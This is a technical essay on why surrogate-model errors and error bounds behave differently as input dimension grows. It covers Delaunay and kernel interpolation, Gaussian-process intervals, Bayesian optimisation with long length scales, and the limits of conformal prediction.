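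Theoretical work has examined whether prior training can avoid the curse. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) proves that, given n noisy samples of a function with s derivatives, a suitably trained transformer can reach a mean squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s + d)). Transformers are the type of network behind TabPFN, and this rate is the square of Stone's rate for ordinary methods. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) reaches the same rate and notes that no method that sees only the n samples can improve on it for all such functions. Prior training can therefore help with functions that resemble the training tables, but smooth functions in general still require a sample size that grows exponentially with d.

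Ordinary neural networks also suffer from the curse of dimensionality, although they did well in Chahrour and Wells' sweep. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) trained wide ReLU networks on noisy samples of a linear function, one of the simplest possible targets. As the sample grew, the error fell more slowly for networks with more input variables. In another experiment, extra data barely helped even with only five inputs.

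The newer results are consistent with the main pattern in the two older sweeps. With n fixed, error rises with d, and the size of the rise depends heavily on the function and the surrogate. None of the newer experiments computes a strict error bound alongside the measured error at each dimension, so Chang and colleagues' sweep remains the direct evidence that the two diverge as d grows.

### What a test on a formula can settle

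A test function with a known formula can show that a bound is wrong. A 95 per cent interval may miss the true value at one query in twenty, but it should not miss by a factor of 100,000, as the Gaussian process interval did with five inputs. This result shows that such an interval can fail badly on a deterministic function, however often it succeeds on others.

An experiment where a bound holds proves much less than one where it fails. The practical RBF bound stayed above the error in every run that Chang and colleagues report, but no theorem supports the bound. The curves are also averages over five seeds, which can hide a single query where the error exceeded the bound.

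A sweep also cannot measure the effect of dimension alone, because the function changes with d. In both older sweeps, swapping any two inputs leaves the output unchanged, so all inputs are equally important. The output of a wing simulation, by contrast, may depend strongly on three shape parameters and hardly at all on the other seventeen. A surrogate may therefore predict that simulation well even if it fails on a product of twenty cosines. Success on a symmetric formula is also limited evidence, because the surrogate may still miss a sudden stall that the formula does not contain.

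## Why measured error levels off while the bound keeps growing

When the training outputs carry little information about f(q), most surrogates predict something close to an average of those outputs. Their error then approaches the trivial predictor's, and adding more input dimensions can't make it much worse. An error bound can keep growing unless its assumptions limit the range of f.

### Falling back on the average

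Inside the convex hull, a Delaunay prediction is a weighted average of training outputs, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. If f(q) lies in that range too, the error can't exceed the width of the range, however far away the training points are.

A simple model gives the level at which the error settles. Suppose the corners of the simplex are so far from the query that their outputs are unrelated to f(q) and to each other, and all these values have the same mean and a variance of σ². For a query at a random position in its simplex, the squares of the weights add up to 2/(d + 2) on average, so the prediction has a variance of 2σ²/(d + 2). The mean squared error is then

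σ² · (1 + 2/(d + 2)),

compared with σ² for the trivial predictor. In twenty dimensions the difference is 9%. The nearest-neighbour predictor returns a single output instead of an average, so under the same conditions its mean squared error is 2σ², twice the trivial predictor's.

Gaussian processes and other surrogates with bell-shaped functions also end up predicting the average, but for a different reason. In *Kernel Interpolation of High Dimensional Scattered Data*, Lin, Chang and Sun (2020) drew 500 random points from the unit cube and computed the matrix of kernel values exp(−‖x − y‖²/2) between them. As the dimension rose from 2 to 100, the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, fell rapidly towards 1. For this matrix, a condition number of 1 means that the kernel value between any two different points is zero. In 100 dimensions the typical squared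 distance is 16.7, which gives a kernel value of about 0.0002. Away from the training points, such a surrogate therefore predicts roughly the constant it started from, which in Chang and colleagues' Gaussian process is the mean of the training outputs.

A longer length scale keeps the kernel values from vanishing, but because distances become alike, the kernel values do too. Wang, Li and Darve (2017), in *On the numerical rank of radial basis function kernels in high dimensions*, studied smooth kernels with the inputs rescaled so that typical distances stay the same as d rises. For a fixed accuracy, and for all but a small share of pairs of points, a single constant eventually suffices to approximate the kernel. Suppose, then, that every kernel value between two different points equals ρ, and that the kernel value of a point with itself is 1. Solving the surrogate's linear equations gives

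prediction = nρ/(1 − ρ + nρ) · (mean of the training outputs).

With 8,192 points and ρ = 0.5, the prediction is 99.99% of the mean, wherever the query is. In practice the distances still differ slightly, but a surrogate can learn only certain simple parts of f from the differences.

### The low-variation function

Chang and colleagues' low-variation function is simple enough for us to calculate the Delaunay error directly. The figures below are calculations from the published formula, not measurements. With ω = 0 the function is

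f(x) = ‖x − c‖²/(2d) − ½,

where every coordinate of c is ½. Its gradient changes by exactly 1/d per unit of distance, so γ = 1/d. For a paraboloid, the sharp bound from the section on computable bounds equals the Delaunay error, which at a query inside the hull is therefore

error = (1/2d) · ( w₀‖x₀ − q‖² + … + w_d‖x_d − q‖² ).

This is the weighted mean squared distance from the query to the corners of its simplex, divided by 2d. Squared distances in the cube grow in proportion to d, and dividing by 2d cancels that growth. If the query is at the centre of the cube, its squared distance to any corner of the simplex is at most d, so the error can't exceed ½ in any dimension. If the corners are typical random points, their mean squared distance from the centre is d/3 and the error is 1/6.

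The trivial predictor's error at the centre is also 1/6, because the mean of f over the cube is −5/24 and its value at the centre is −9/24 in every dimension.

With 8,192 points, the corners are closer than typical points, and we can estimate how much closer. The Delaunay simplex gives the smallest weighted mean squared distance among all ways to write the query as a weighted average of training points. A set of 2d random points spread symmetrically around the centre encloses it with probability one half. So in at least half of all samples, the weighted mean squared distance is no larger than the squared distance to the 2d-th nearest training point. It is never smaller than the squared distance to the nearest one. The second column of the table gives this range for random points, and a Sobol sample should behave similarly.

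| Dimension d | Delaunay error at the centre (calculated range) | Trivial predictor's error at the centre | Trivial predictor's root-mean-square error over the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00004 to 0.00016 | 0.167 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.167 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.167 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.167 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.167 | 0.03 |

The calculated error rises about a hundredfold between two and five inputs, but only about twofold between ten and twenty. The logarithmic vertical axis of Chang and colleagues' chart runs from 10⁻⁴ to 10³, so a doubling takes up about 4% of its height and looks almost flat. By this calculation, the Delaunay surrogate's error near the centre at d = 20 was still two to three times smaller than the trivial predictor's, and would have kept rising slowly in higher dimensions.

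### A term that the samples hide

The high-variation function is half the mean of the squared z's minus half the product of d cosines. Each squared cosine averages ½ over the cube, so the root-mean-square size of the product is 2^(−d/2), which is 0.18 with five inputs and 0.001 with twenty.

The product is much larger near the centre. At a distance of 0.1, its size is about 0.8 however many inputs there are, because the product there depends almost entirely on the sum of the squared inputs, which is fixed at 0.01. The cosine term therefore contributes about 0.4 to f at the queries. With twenty inputs, it contributes only about 0.0005 to the training outputs, while the rest of the function has a spread of 0.07. Someone who knew the formula could still recover the term from exact outputs, but a general-purpose surrogate is in effect fitting values from a paraboloid, so it misses by about 0.4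 at the queries.

This also explains why the error levelled off so early. At a squared distance r² from the centre, the size of the product is roughly exp(−2π²r²). With three inputs, the corners of the simplex around the centre are typically so close that the product there is more than three quarters of its size at the centre. With five inputs, the corners are farther away and the product falls to between 6% and a third of its central size. Most of the term is therefore already hidden with five inputs, and hiding the rest adds little to the error.

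Since z = x − ½, each cosine is negative at the centre, so the product is positive when d is even and negative when d is odd. The Delaunay surrogate's prediction for the paraboloid is always too high inside the hull. Missing the cosine term adds to this error when the number of inputs is even and partly cancels it when the number is odd. By this calculation, the error near the centre should be close to 0.5 with twenty inputs and close to 0.3 with nineteen, which anyone could check with the published code. If so, part of any movement in the measured curve comes from whether d is even, not from how sparse the data are.

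### Where the growth of the bound comes from

The simplified Delaunay bound has two terms. The curvature term is γh²/2, where h is the diameter of a simplex. The gradient-error term is the curvature term multiplied by √d and by the ratio of the longest edge to the smallest singular value. For the low-variation function, γ is 1/d and squared distances between training points are typically about 2d/3, so γh² stays roughly constant as d rises, and all the growth in the bound comes from √d and the ratio.

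If we treat the edges of a simplex as random vectors, the ratio of edge length to smallest singular value grows roughly in proportion to d. The strict bound then grows like √d · d = d^(3/2), increasing eightfold from five inputs to twenty. The relaxed bound instead uses the average singular value, which grows in proportion to edge length, so this bound grows like √d and doubles over the same range. This argument is heuristic because Delaunay simplices are not random and the relaxed bound also uses an estimate of γ. If the plotted bound more than doubles, the extra growth must come from that estimate or from the simplices' irregular shapes.

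For the low-variation function, the gap between the error and the formula's bound widens because the formula is loose, so the greater uncertainty that Chang and colleagues cite can't be the whole explanation. The sharp bound, computed from the same simplex with the same γ, equals the error, so it levels off too. A user who knew that γ was 1/d could have guaranteed an error below 0.1 near the centre with twenty inputs.

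In other cases the bound has to grow. If γ stays fixed while inputs are added, the sharp bound at the centre grows in proportion to d, because it covers paraboloids whose range grows in proportion to d. The bound for Lipschitz functions under Euclidean distance grew for the same reason. The simulated function's outputs may stay within the same range at every d, but neither γ nor L reflects that.

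The bound stops growing if the assumptions include the range of f. When a prediction lies within that range, its error can't exceed the range's width, so the width can replace any larger bound. Novak and Woźniakowski's smooth functions have a limited range by definition, so the best guarantee for them never exceeds the initial error. A worst-case guarantee can therefore level off for the same reason as a measured error, but the value it reaches is of no use to the designer.

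Bounds for kernel surrogates can grow while the function stays the same, because the norm ‖f‖ depends on the kernel, which changes with d. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, estimated the norm of f(x) = x₁ from 7,500 random samples and found that it rose as they added irrelevant inputs. For a family of kernels that are products over the inputs, they also prove that the norm tends to infinity as d grows for any non-constant function that is a product of a fixed number of functions, each of one input. A kernel surrogate can still learn x₁ well from a moderate sample, even as the bound grows.

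### The scale of the outputs and the choice of queries

The plateau on the low-variation function also depends on the division by d in its formula. Without it, the function would be ½‖x − c‖² plus a constant, and every output, and therefore every Delaunay error, would be d times larger. With the same surrogate and training points, the error near the centre would then be between 1.2 and 1.8 with twenty inputs and between 11 and 14 with a hundred. An experimenter who left out the division would have reported that error grows without limit. Neither version is more correct, and dividing each error by the spread of the outputs at that dimension would give the same result for both.

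The location of the queries matters as much. Away from the centre, the low-variation function becomes easier to predict as d rises, even for the trivial predictor, which ignores the inputs. This is because the function is a mean of d independent terms, and such a mean varies less as d grows. Its standard deviation over the whole cube is 0.32/√d, which is the trivial predictor's root-mean-square error in the last column of the table. That error halves between five inputs and twenty, while the same predictor's error at the centre stays at 1/6.

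With twenty inputs, the value at the centre is 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, and with a hundred it is more than five below. If a sweep draws its queries at random from the cube, a surrogate's error could fall as inputs are added even if the surrogate has learned nothing from the data. The flat, rising and falling curves all come from the same function and the same kind of sample.

### Kernels learn one polynomial degree at a time

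The explanation so far rests on one formula and one surrogate, but for kernel methods there is a theory that describes the error on a given function f rather than on the worst one. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a result for random inputs on a sphere in d dimensions and rotationally invariant kernels, whose values don't change when all the inputs are rotated together. If n is well below d^(k+1), no method using such a kernel has a lower mean squared error than the best polynomial of degree k. If n is also well above dᵏ, kernel ridge regression reaches that error. Kernel ridge regression is the smoothed version of the RBF surrogate, and it does best as the smoothing goes to zero and it interpolates the data.

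The reason is the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the surrogate favours each pattern in the data. *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a staircase. There are about dᵏ patterns of degree k, each with an eigenvalue of about 1/dᵏ. Roughly, n samples are enough to learn the patterns with eigenvalues above 1/n, so the surrogate learns all linear patterns once n passes d, all quadratic ones once n passes d², and so on. As d rises with n fixed, it loses the highest-degree patterns first.

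For 8,192 samples, k = log n / log d is 3.0 with twenty inputs and just under 2 with a hundred. This suggests that a kernel surrogate in twenty dimensions can still learn quadratic functions such as the paraboloid. Counting coefficients also gives degree 3, since a polynomial in twenty variables has 1,771 coefficients at degree 3 and 10,626 at degree 4. But the theory describes the limit of large d, and the two calculations differ when d is smaller. With ten inputs, the formula gives 3.9, while counting coefficients gives 6, since a polynomial of degree 6 has 8,008.

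The cosine product is at the other extreme. A polynomial term is uncorrelated with it over the cube unless the term includes every input raised to at least the second power. Such a term has degree at least 2d, which is 40 for twenty inputs and far higher than any degree that 8,192 samples could support.

Donhauser and colleagues ran a sweep that shows these steps, with n fixed and d rising. They fitted noiseless values of 2x₁³ with a kernel surrogate and divided its mean squared error by that of predicting zero, which is the trivial predictor for this function. With few inputs the error was near zero. As they added irrelevant inputs, it rose to a plateau where the surrogate did only as well as the best linear function. For normally distributed inputs, that plateau works out to 40% of the trivial predictor's error. They also fitted sin(2πx₁) from 100 points, and the fitted curve flattened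 into a straight line as d grew. Measured error can therefore level off well below the trivial predictor's, at the error of a simpler model, and then rise again when the surrogate loses the next degree.

Choosing a different length scale probably does not help. Donhauser and colleagues show that if the length scale is too short, the surrogate tends to zero almost everywhere and learns nothing consistently. For some common kernels, including the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − y‖), they prove that the limit on the degree persists even as the length scale tends to infinity. They conjecture that no length scale in between removes the limit.

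Their theorem covers more kinds of data than Ghorbani and colleagues' sphere, including independent inputs with bounded ranges, but its limit is looser. For 8,192 samples and twenty inputs, the limit is a polynomial of degree 12, compared with 3 for the sphere. *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025) tightens the limit for general data to ⌊4q/3⌋ when n grows like d^q, which is 4 in this example. The conjectured limit is ⌊q⌋, and the paper shows that one standard set of polynomials can't be used to prove it.

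A second line of work concerns how the error falls as n grows together with d. *Optimal Rate of Kernel Regression in Large Dimensions* (2023) introduced the term "periodic plateau" for an error that alternately levels off and falls. Zhou and colleagues extend the result from kernels on the sphere to a wide family that includes the Gaussian kernel on normally distributed inputs. For noisy outputs and functions whose norm stays bounded as d grows, the mean squared error is of order 1/d for every n between d and d². It then falls to order 1/d² as n rises to d³, and stays there until n reaches d⁴. If we apply these rates to twenty inputs and ignore constants, 8,192 samples are just past the start of a plateau that ends at 160,000, so doubling or even quadrupling the number of simulations would bring little improvement.

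These plateaus appear as n grows, while Chang and colleagues' appears as d grows with n fixed. Both come from the same staircase. A bounded norm is also a strong assumption, because the norm of even f(x) = x₁ can grow with d. For a fixed function without that assumption, *On the Pinsker bound of inner product kernel regression in large dimensions* (2024) summarises earlier results showing that when n grows like d^γ, the error tends to zero only if the function is a polynomial of degree at most γ.

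Results from Bayesian optimisation agree with the theory. This method uses a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to choose which input to try next in the search for the best output. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tested polynomial kernels of increasing degree, which can approximate the usual bell-shaped kernel on a sphere as closely as desired. The paper reports, as a surprise, that degrees above one were rarely needed to match the best existing methods.

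The theory doesn't cover every surrogate. A Delaunay surrogate is not a kernel method, and neural networks behave like rotationally invariant kernels only when they are so wide that training barely changes their weights. Ghorbani and colleagues simulated two such simplified networks. One did no better than the trivial predictor on a quadratic function with 20 to 100 inputs, and the other did no better on a cubic. The limit in these simulations was the number of neurons, which plays the same role as the number of samples. When the researchers used their knowledge of the cubic to align the neurons with the individual inputs, the error was much lower. A network that finds such directions during training can escape the limit on degree, but this result doesn't show that ordinary training will find them.

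### Noise

All these plateaus can occur with exact outputs. When the outputs contain noise, an interpolating surrogate reproduces the noise at every training point, and high dimension then has an effect that helps. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, analysed Delaunay interpolation of noisy values of a function that varies smoothly. As n grows with d fixed, the expected squared gap between the prediction and the noise-free function is at most

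2/(d + 2) · (variance of the noise).

This is the same factor as at the start of this section, and it arises in the same way. Half the noise variance can remain in two dimensions and 9% in twenty, whereas all of it remains in a nearest-neighbour prediction.

The difference is greater for two-class classification. Suppose one corner of a simplex has the wrong label and all the others are right. Belkin and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong in about 1/d of the simplex, while rounding the Delaunay prediction to the nearer class gives the wrong answer in only 1/2ᵈ of it.

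They call this a blessing of dimensionality but add in a footnote that the usual curse remains. Their full bound, for outputs between 0 and 1, has further terms for the size of the simplices and for queries outside the hull, where they predict ½. With 8,192 points in a twenty-dimensional ball, more than 99% of queries are outside the hull, and the term for those queries alone is close to ¼, the largest variance an output between 0 and 1 can have. For a fixed sample, averaging in high dimension removes the noise but also most of the function's variation.

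Kernel interpolation behaves differently when d is fixed and n grows. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, added random noise of +1 or −1 to a smooth function and interpolated the result with the Laplace kernel. They prove that, for odd d, the mean squared error stays above a positive constant however large the sample is. This holds for every kernel width, even one chosen after looking at the data.

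The proof splits the possible kernel widths into two cases at about n^(−1/d), the typical gap between neighbouring points. If the kernel is at least about that wide, the surrogate can't change quickly, so it stays close to the noisy value in a small region around each training point. These regions shrink as n grows, but there are more of them, and together they keep a constant share of the volume. If the kernel is narrower, the surrogate drops towards zero between the training points and misses part of the true function. A fixed sample in high dimension produces the same fall towards a default value.

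Later work shows that the result holds beyond this kernel. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) considers any function that passes through all the noisy outputs and is nearly as smooth as such a function can be, with smoothness measured by the size of its derivatives. For a range of such measures, the error again stays above a positive constant as n grows. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (Yang, 2025) shows that kernel interpolation is also inconsistent under measures of error that can also count errors in the derivatives.

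Some interpolating methods can still approach the best possible error as the sample grows. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reviews a result that adding narrow spikes to a kernel can make interpolation consistent in fixed dimension, since the spikes pass through the noisy values without disturbing the smooth curve between them. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies a method that averages all the outputs with weights of 1/(distance)^β, using data in which some class labels are wrong. The error tends to the best possible value only when β exactly equals the dimension d. With a larger β, nearby points have too much influence and some error remains, though it is limited by the share of wrong labels. With a smaller β, the method can fail completely because distant points dominate the average.

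## Statistical uncertainty estimates in high dimension

A Gaussian process predicts roughly the mean of the training outputs when a query is far from all the data, but it also returns a variance with every prediction. The aerodynamics group could use this variance to judge how much to trust the predicted ratio for its new wing shape. As the data become sparser, the variance rises towards a fixed maximum, whereas many deterministic bounds grow without limit.

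### The variance and its ceiling

Before it receives any data, a Gaussian process has a prior mean m and a prior variance σ², usually the same at every input. Let y be the list of training outputs, K the matrix of correlations between training points, and k(q) the list of correlations between the query and each training point. For exact outputs,

mean at q = m + k(q)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m) and
variance at q = σ² · ( 1 − k(q)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(q) ).

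With a single training point, whose output is y₁ and whose correlation with the query is ρ, the prediction and its variance become m + ρ(y₁ − m) and σ²(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.9, the prediction lies 90% of the way from m to y₁, and the standard deviation is 44% of σ. If ρ is 0.1, the prediction lies 10% of the way, and the standard deviation is 99.5% of σ. As all the correlations approach zero, the prediction approaches m and the variance approaches its maximum, σ².

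The length scale ℓ determines how soon this happens. The squared-exponential kernel gives two points at distance r a correlation of exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)). In the unit cube, the squared distance between two random points averages d/6, so with ℓ = 0.5 the correlation at the typical distance is exp(−d/3), which is 0.37 in three dimensions and 0.0013 in twenty.

Thousands of weak correlations with the query can still add up. If the training points are nearly uncorrelated with one another, they reduce the variance by a fraction roughly equal to the sum of their squared correlations with the query. For 8,192 random points in thirty dimensions, this sum averages about 0.01, so the variance is within about 1% of its maximum. In twenty dimensions the sum is about 1, which is too large for the approximation to hold, but the data still lower the variance noticeably.

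Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, measured the same effect by how much information a set of evaluations provides about the function. With ℓ = 0.5 and 24 inputs, 5,000 well-spread points looked no different on their chart from uncorrelated points. With 18 inputs, a difference became visible only after about 3,000 points.

At the ceiling, the usual interval of two standard deviations runs from m − 2σ to m + 2σ. If the training outputs are nearly uncorrelated, the standard estimate of σ is their spread around m. The interval is then the mean of the training outputs plus or minus two of their standard deviations, which the designer could have calculated without a surrogate. Unlike a Lipschitz constant alone, the prior variance limits the plausible range of f.

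Once prediction error has leveled off, a wide interval can contain the true value even if the model has learned nothing. This may be why the interval in Chang and colleagues' sweep exceeded the error only at high d.

The interval also applies to one query at a time. A bound that holds at every input at once has to be wider, and it does grow with dimension, because the function has nearly independent values in more places and so is more likely to take an extreme value in at least one of them. In *A Uniform Error Bound for Stochastic Kriging*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues derive such a bound for noisy simulations, assuming that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. They multiply the standard deviation by √(2 log(M/δ)), where M is the number of balls of a chosen radius needed to cover the region and δ is the permitted probability of failure, and add a correction for points between the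 balls' centres. With a radius of 0.01, a δ of 5% and their upper limit on M, the multiplier for the unit cube is 7.8 in five dimensions and 15.8 in twenty.

### Length scales that grow with dimension

Letting ℓ grow in proportion to √d cancels the growth in distances. With ℓ = √(d/12), which equals 0.5 in three dimensions, the correlation at the typical distance is 0.37 for every d. But this scaling assumes much more about f.

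To see what it assumes, measure all inputs from the centre of the cube. A random point's squared distance from the centre is about d/12. For two points at exactly that distance, with an angle θ between them, the kernel equals

exp(−λ + λ cos θ) = e^(−λ) · (1 + λ cos θ + λ² cos² θ/2 + …), where λ = d/(12ℓ²).

The term with cosⁱ θ corresponds to polynomials of degree i in the inputs, and its share of the prior variance is e^(−λ)λⁱ/i!. When λ is 1, the constant and linear terms each have 37%, quadratic terms 18%, cubic terms 6%, and all higher terms together 2%.

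| Dimension d | Typical correlation, ℓ = 0.5 | Prior variance in terms up to cubic, ℓ = 0.5 | Length scale that keeps the correlation at 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 98% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 91% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 57% | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.0013 | 10% | 1.29 |
| 30 | 0.00005 | 1% | 1.58 |

With the length scales in the last column, the share up to cubic terms is 98% in every row. These shares are approximate, especially at low d, where distances from the centre vary more.

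In twenty dimensions, 8,192 samples can determine a polynomial of degree 3 but not one of degree 4. With ℓ = 0.5, about 90% of the prior variance therefore lies in terms that the sample can't fully determine. With ℓ = 1.29, only about 2% does, and the interval could be about seven times narrower than at the ceiling. Both intervals come from the same table. The narrower one is right if the simulation is close to a cubic polynomial, but far too narrow if it contains something like the product of twenty cosines.

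In principle, the data can show which length scale is better, because the outputs are more probable under some values than others, but in high dimension they may provide little information. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, drew functions of 50 inputs from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1, then estimated the length scale with a prior that favoured values near one third. Even with 1,000 observations, the estimate stayed at one third.

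The problem is worse when each input has its own length scale, as is usual. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, point out that the training data constrain the length scales only through the distances between pairs of training points. Ten points form 45 pairs, so with more than 45 inputs, some changes to the length scales leave the fit to the data unchanged. Those changes still affect the correlations between the training points and a new query, and therefore the predicted mean and variance there. This counting argument does not apply to 8,192 points and twenty inputs, but Tang and colleagues also show that some combinations of length scales can remain poorly determined when there are more pairs than inputs.

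### Bayesian optimisation with thousands of inputs

The strongest evidence for longer length scales comes from Bayesian optimisation. This method chooses each new evaluation by scoring candidate inputs with an acquisition function. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best output so far under the model. For years, practitioners thought the method stopped working above 15 or 20 input dimensions.

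Hvarfner and colleagues made two main changes to the standard method. They fixed the prior variance at the spread of the outputs, and they gave each length scale a prior that shifts upwards in proportion to √d. With the length scales at the prior's most probable value, two random points have a correlation of about 0.14 in any dimension. They tested the method on a car design problem with 124 inputs, two statistical model tuning problems with 180 and 388 inputs, and two simulated robots, Ant and Humanoid, with 888 and 6,392 inputs. Each run started from 30 points. Budgets on these problems are around 1,000 evaluations, which is fewer than the number of inputs in Humanoid.

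The comparison included TuRBO (which searches within a region that it shrinks or expands), SAASBO (which assumes that only a few inputs matter), and methods that search in lower-dimensional subspaces. Over 20 repetitions, the modified standard method found the best values on three of the five problems and the second-best on the other two. SAASBO did best on the car problem, and a subspace method did best on Ant, where its starting points gave it an advantage.

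Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, using eleven problems with 30 to 388 inputs. With the squared-exponential kernel and a common starting value of 0.69 for every length scale, the standard method did well up to 180 inputs and badly on most of the larger problems. Starting the length scales at √d instead brought it close to the best methods. A Matérn kernel, whose correlations fall more slowly with distance, did the same even with a starting value of 0.69.

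### Three explanations

Hvarfner and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the prior. A prior with short length scales assumes a function so complicated that no practical number of evaluations could reveal its overall shape. In their view, the method improved because the new prior assumes a simpler function.

Xu and colleagues instead blame the numerical fitting. Software usually fits the length scales by following the gradient of the likelihood, the probability of the training outputs under the model. If all the correlations are practically zero, the effect of a small change in a length scale is lost to rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the gradient vanishes and the length scale stays where it started. Xu and colleagues checked this with 500 training points and two test functions. With a starting value of 0.5, the squared-exponential model had a mean squared error below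 0.2 for 50 and 100 inputs, but about 1.0 for 200, the same as the trivial predictor's error for standardised outputs. (Their kernel omits the factor of 2, so their 0.5 corresponds to 0.35 in the formula above.) The Matérn model failed in the same way at 400 inputs.

A further test supported this explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues dropped the prior on the length scales and changed only their starting value, to √d/10. They also proposed some candidates near the best points found so far. The combination did better than Hvarfner and colleagues' method on the car and Ant, and slightly worse on the 180-input problem and Humanoid. With a fixed starting value of 0.69, fitting failed on Ant and Humanoid. A prior that favours long length scales is therefore sufficient for good results, but it isn't necessary if the fitting can reach long length scales without it.

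Papenmeier and colleagues argue that success in optimizing functions of around 1,000 inputs comes from local search, not from a well-fitting surrogate. Their candidates include copies of the best points found so far with about twenty inputs changed, so the search stays near those points even when the surrogate's predictions are no help.

The latest comparison counts against part of this argument. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds on the five problems above and one with 60 inputs. On the problems they show, Hvarfner and colleagues' method did as well without the nearby candidates as with them, and restricting it to a TuRBO-style region didn't improve it. TuRBO did need nearby candidates, probably because it can't improve its candidates by following a gradient.

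A search can still stay local even when nothing in the algorithm forces it to. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that when the training points are nearly uncorrelated, expected improvement is higher for a candidate that is well correlated with the best point so far than for one in an unexplored region. If the length scales are short, such a candidate has to be close to the best point. The evidence therefore shows that special local sampling isn't required, but local search may still be the reason for success.

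Tang and colleagues found that another simplification, replacing the separate length scales with a single shared one, often led to better values, even on functions whose inputs differed in importance. The advantage disappeared when these differences were very strong, because they could then be detected from the data.

All these rankings depend on a small set of problems. Papenmeier and colleagues warn that the car and the 180-input problem have a simple structure that suits long length scales. Doumont and colleagues found that a different method led by a wide margin on each of three artificial functions. They also found that some published comparisons used faulty or outdated versions of the standard method, which made newer methods look better than they were.

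### Finding a good input and predicting everywhere

Bayesian optimisation can succeed with a surrogate that predicts badly over most of the region. With 6,392 inputs, 1,000 evaluations can't determine even a linear function, which has 6,393 coefficients. But to improve on the best point so far, the optimiser only needs a direction in which the output rises. If it learns the slope near that point along k random directions out of d, the steepest slope within those directions is typically √(k/d) of the steepest slope overall. This is half for 100 directions out of 400, and 40% for 1,000 out of 6,392.

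*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* compared the two tasks. A squared-exponential model generally predicted better than a linear one when both were trained on 400 well-spread points and tested on 100 others. It had no advantage when both were trained on 400 points from a search and tested on the next 100 that the search chose. One possible reason is that the search stays in a small area, where even a complicated function is nearly linear. This would also explain why a suitably modified linear model can match the best optimisers with up to 6,392 inputs.

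In searches of around 20,000 evaluations, Doumont and colleagues fitted the Gaussian process to only the last 100. The results were competitive with those of a much more complex method that uses all the evaluations.

An optimiser also checks each prediction by evaluating the function, so a wrong prediction uses up one evaluation. The aerodynamics group has no simulations left to correct its mistakes. The scores in these studies are the best values found, which don't measure whether the model's intervals contain the true outputs at other inputs.

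### Intervals from held-out errors

Conformal prediction requires no assumptions about f. The group holds back m rows, fits any surrogate to the rest, and sorts the absolute errors on the held-back rows. For 95% coverage with 999 held-back rows, it uses the 950th smallest error as the half-width of the interval around every new prediction.

This works because, if the new query is a random draw from the same population as the held-back rows, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. The argument holds for any function, surrogate and number of inputs. The 95% is an average over possible sets of held-back rows as well as over queries, but with 999 rows the coverage for a particular set typically differs from 95% by only about 0.7 percentage points.

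Measured errors determine the interval's width, so if they level off as inputs are added, the width does too. A surrogate that has learned nothing has an interval about as wide as the spread of the outputs. The guarantee holds without better coverage of the input space, which is needed only to narrow the interval.

Prediction intervals can have the correct average coverage and still fail in a particular region, as Chang and colleagues' low-variation function illustrates. If the surrogate is the trivial predictor and the queries come from the whole cube, its errors are roughly normally distributed, and the 95% interval has a half-width of about 0.28 with five inputs and 0.14 with twenty. The error at the centre of the cube is 0.17 in both cases, so the interval there contains the true value with five inputs but misses it with twenty, although overall coverage is 95% in both. The region around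 the centre takes up so little of the twenty-dimensional cube that failures there have no visible effect on the average.

A common refinement divides each held-out error by the Gaussian process's standard deviation before sorting, then multiplies the resulting half-width by the standard deviation at the query. This widens the interval where predictions are less certain. But once the standard deviation is close to its maximum almost everywhere, the interval again has nearly the same width everywhere.

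### Why coverage at each input is impossible

A designer would prefer a 95% guarantee for their particular wing shape. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can give such a guarantee with intervals of finite average width if the inputs vary continuously and the method assumes nothing about the function.

The reason resembles the fooling function argument from the worst-case theorems. We can change f inside a ball around the query so small that the sample almost certainly has no point in it. The method then receives the same table and returns the same interval, but f(q) could now be any number. The interval would therefore have to contain each possible number at least 95% of the time, which makes its average width infinite.

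*The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) considers the weaker requirement of 95% coverage within every group of inputs that makes up at least 1% of the population. An interval with 99.95% overall coverage satisfies it, because even if all the failures fell into one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. The paper shows that essentially nothing better is possible without further assumptions. Conformal prediction needs at least 1,999 held-back rows to reach 99.95% coverage, and with exactly that many, the half-width is the largest error on those rows.

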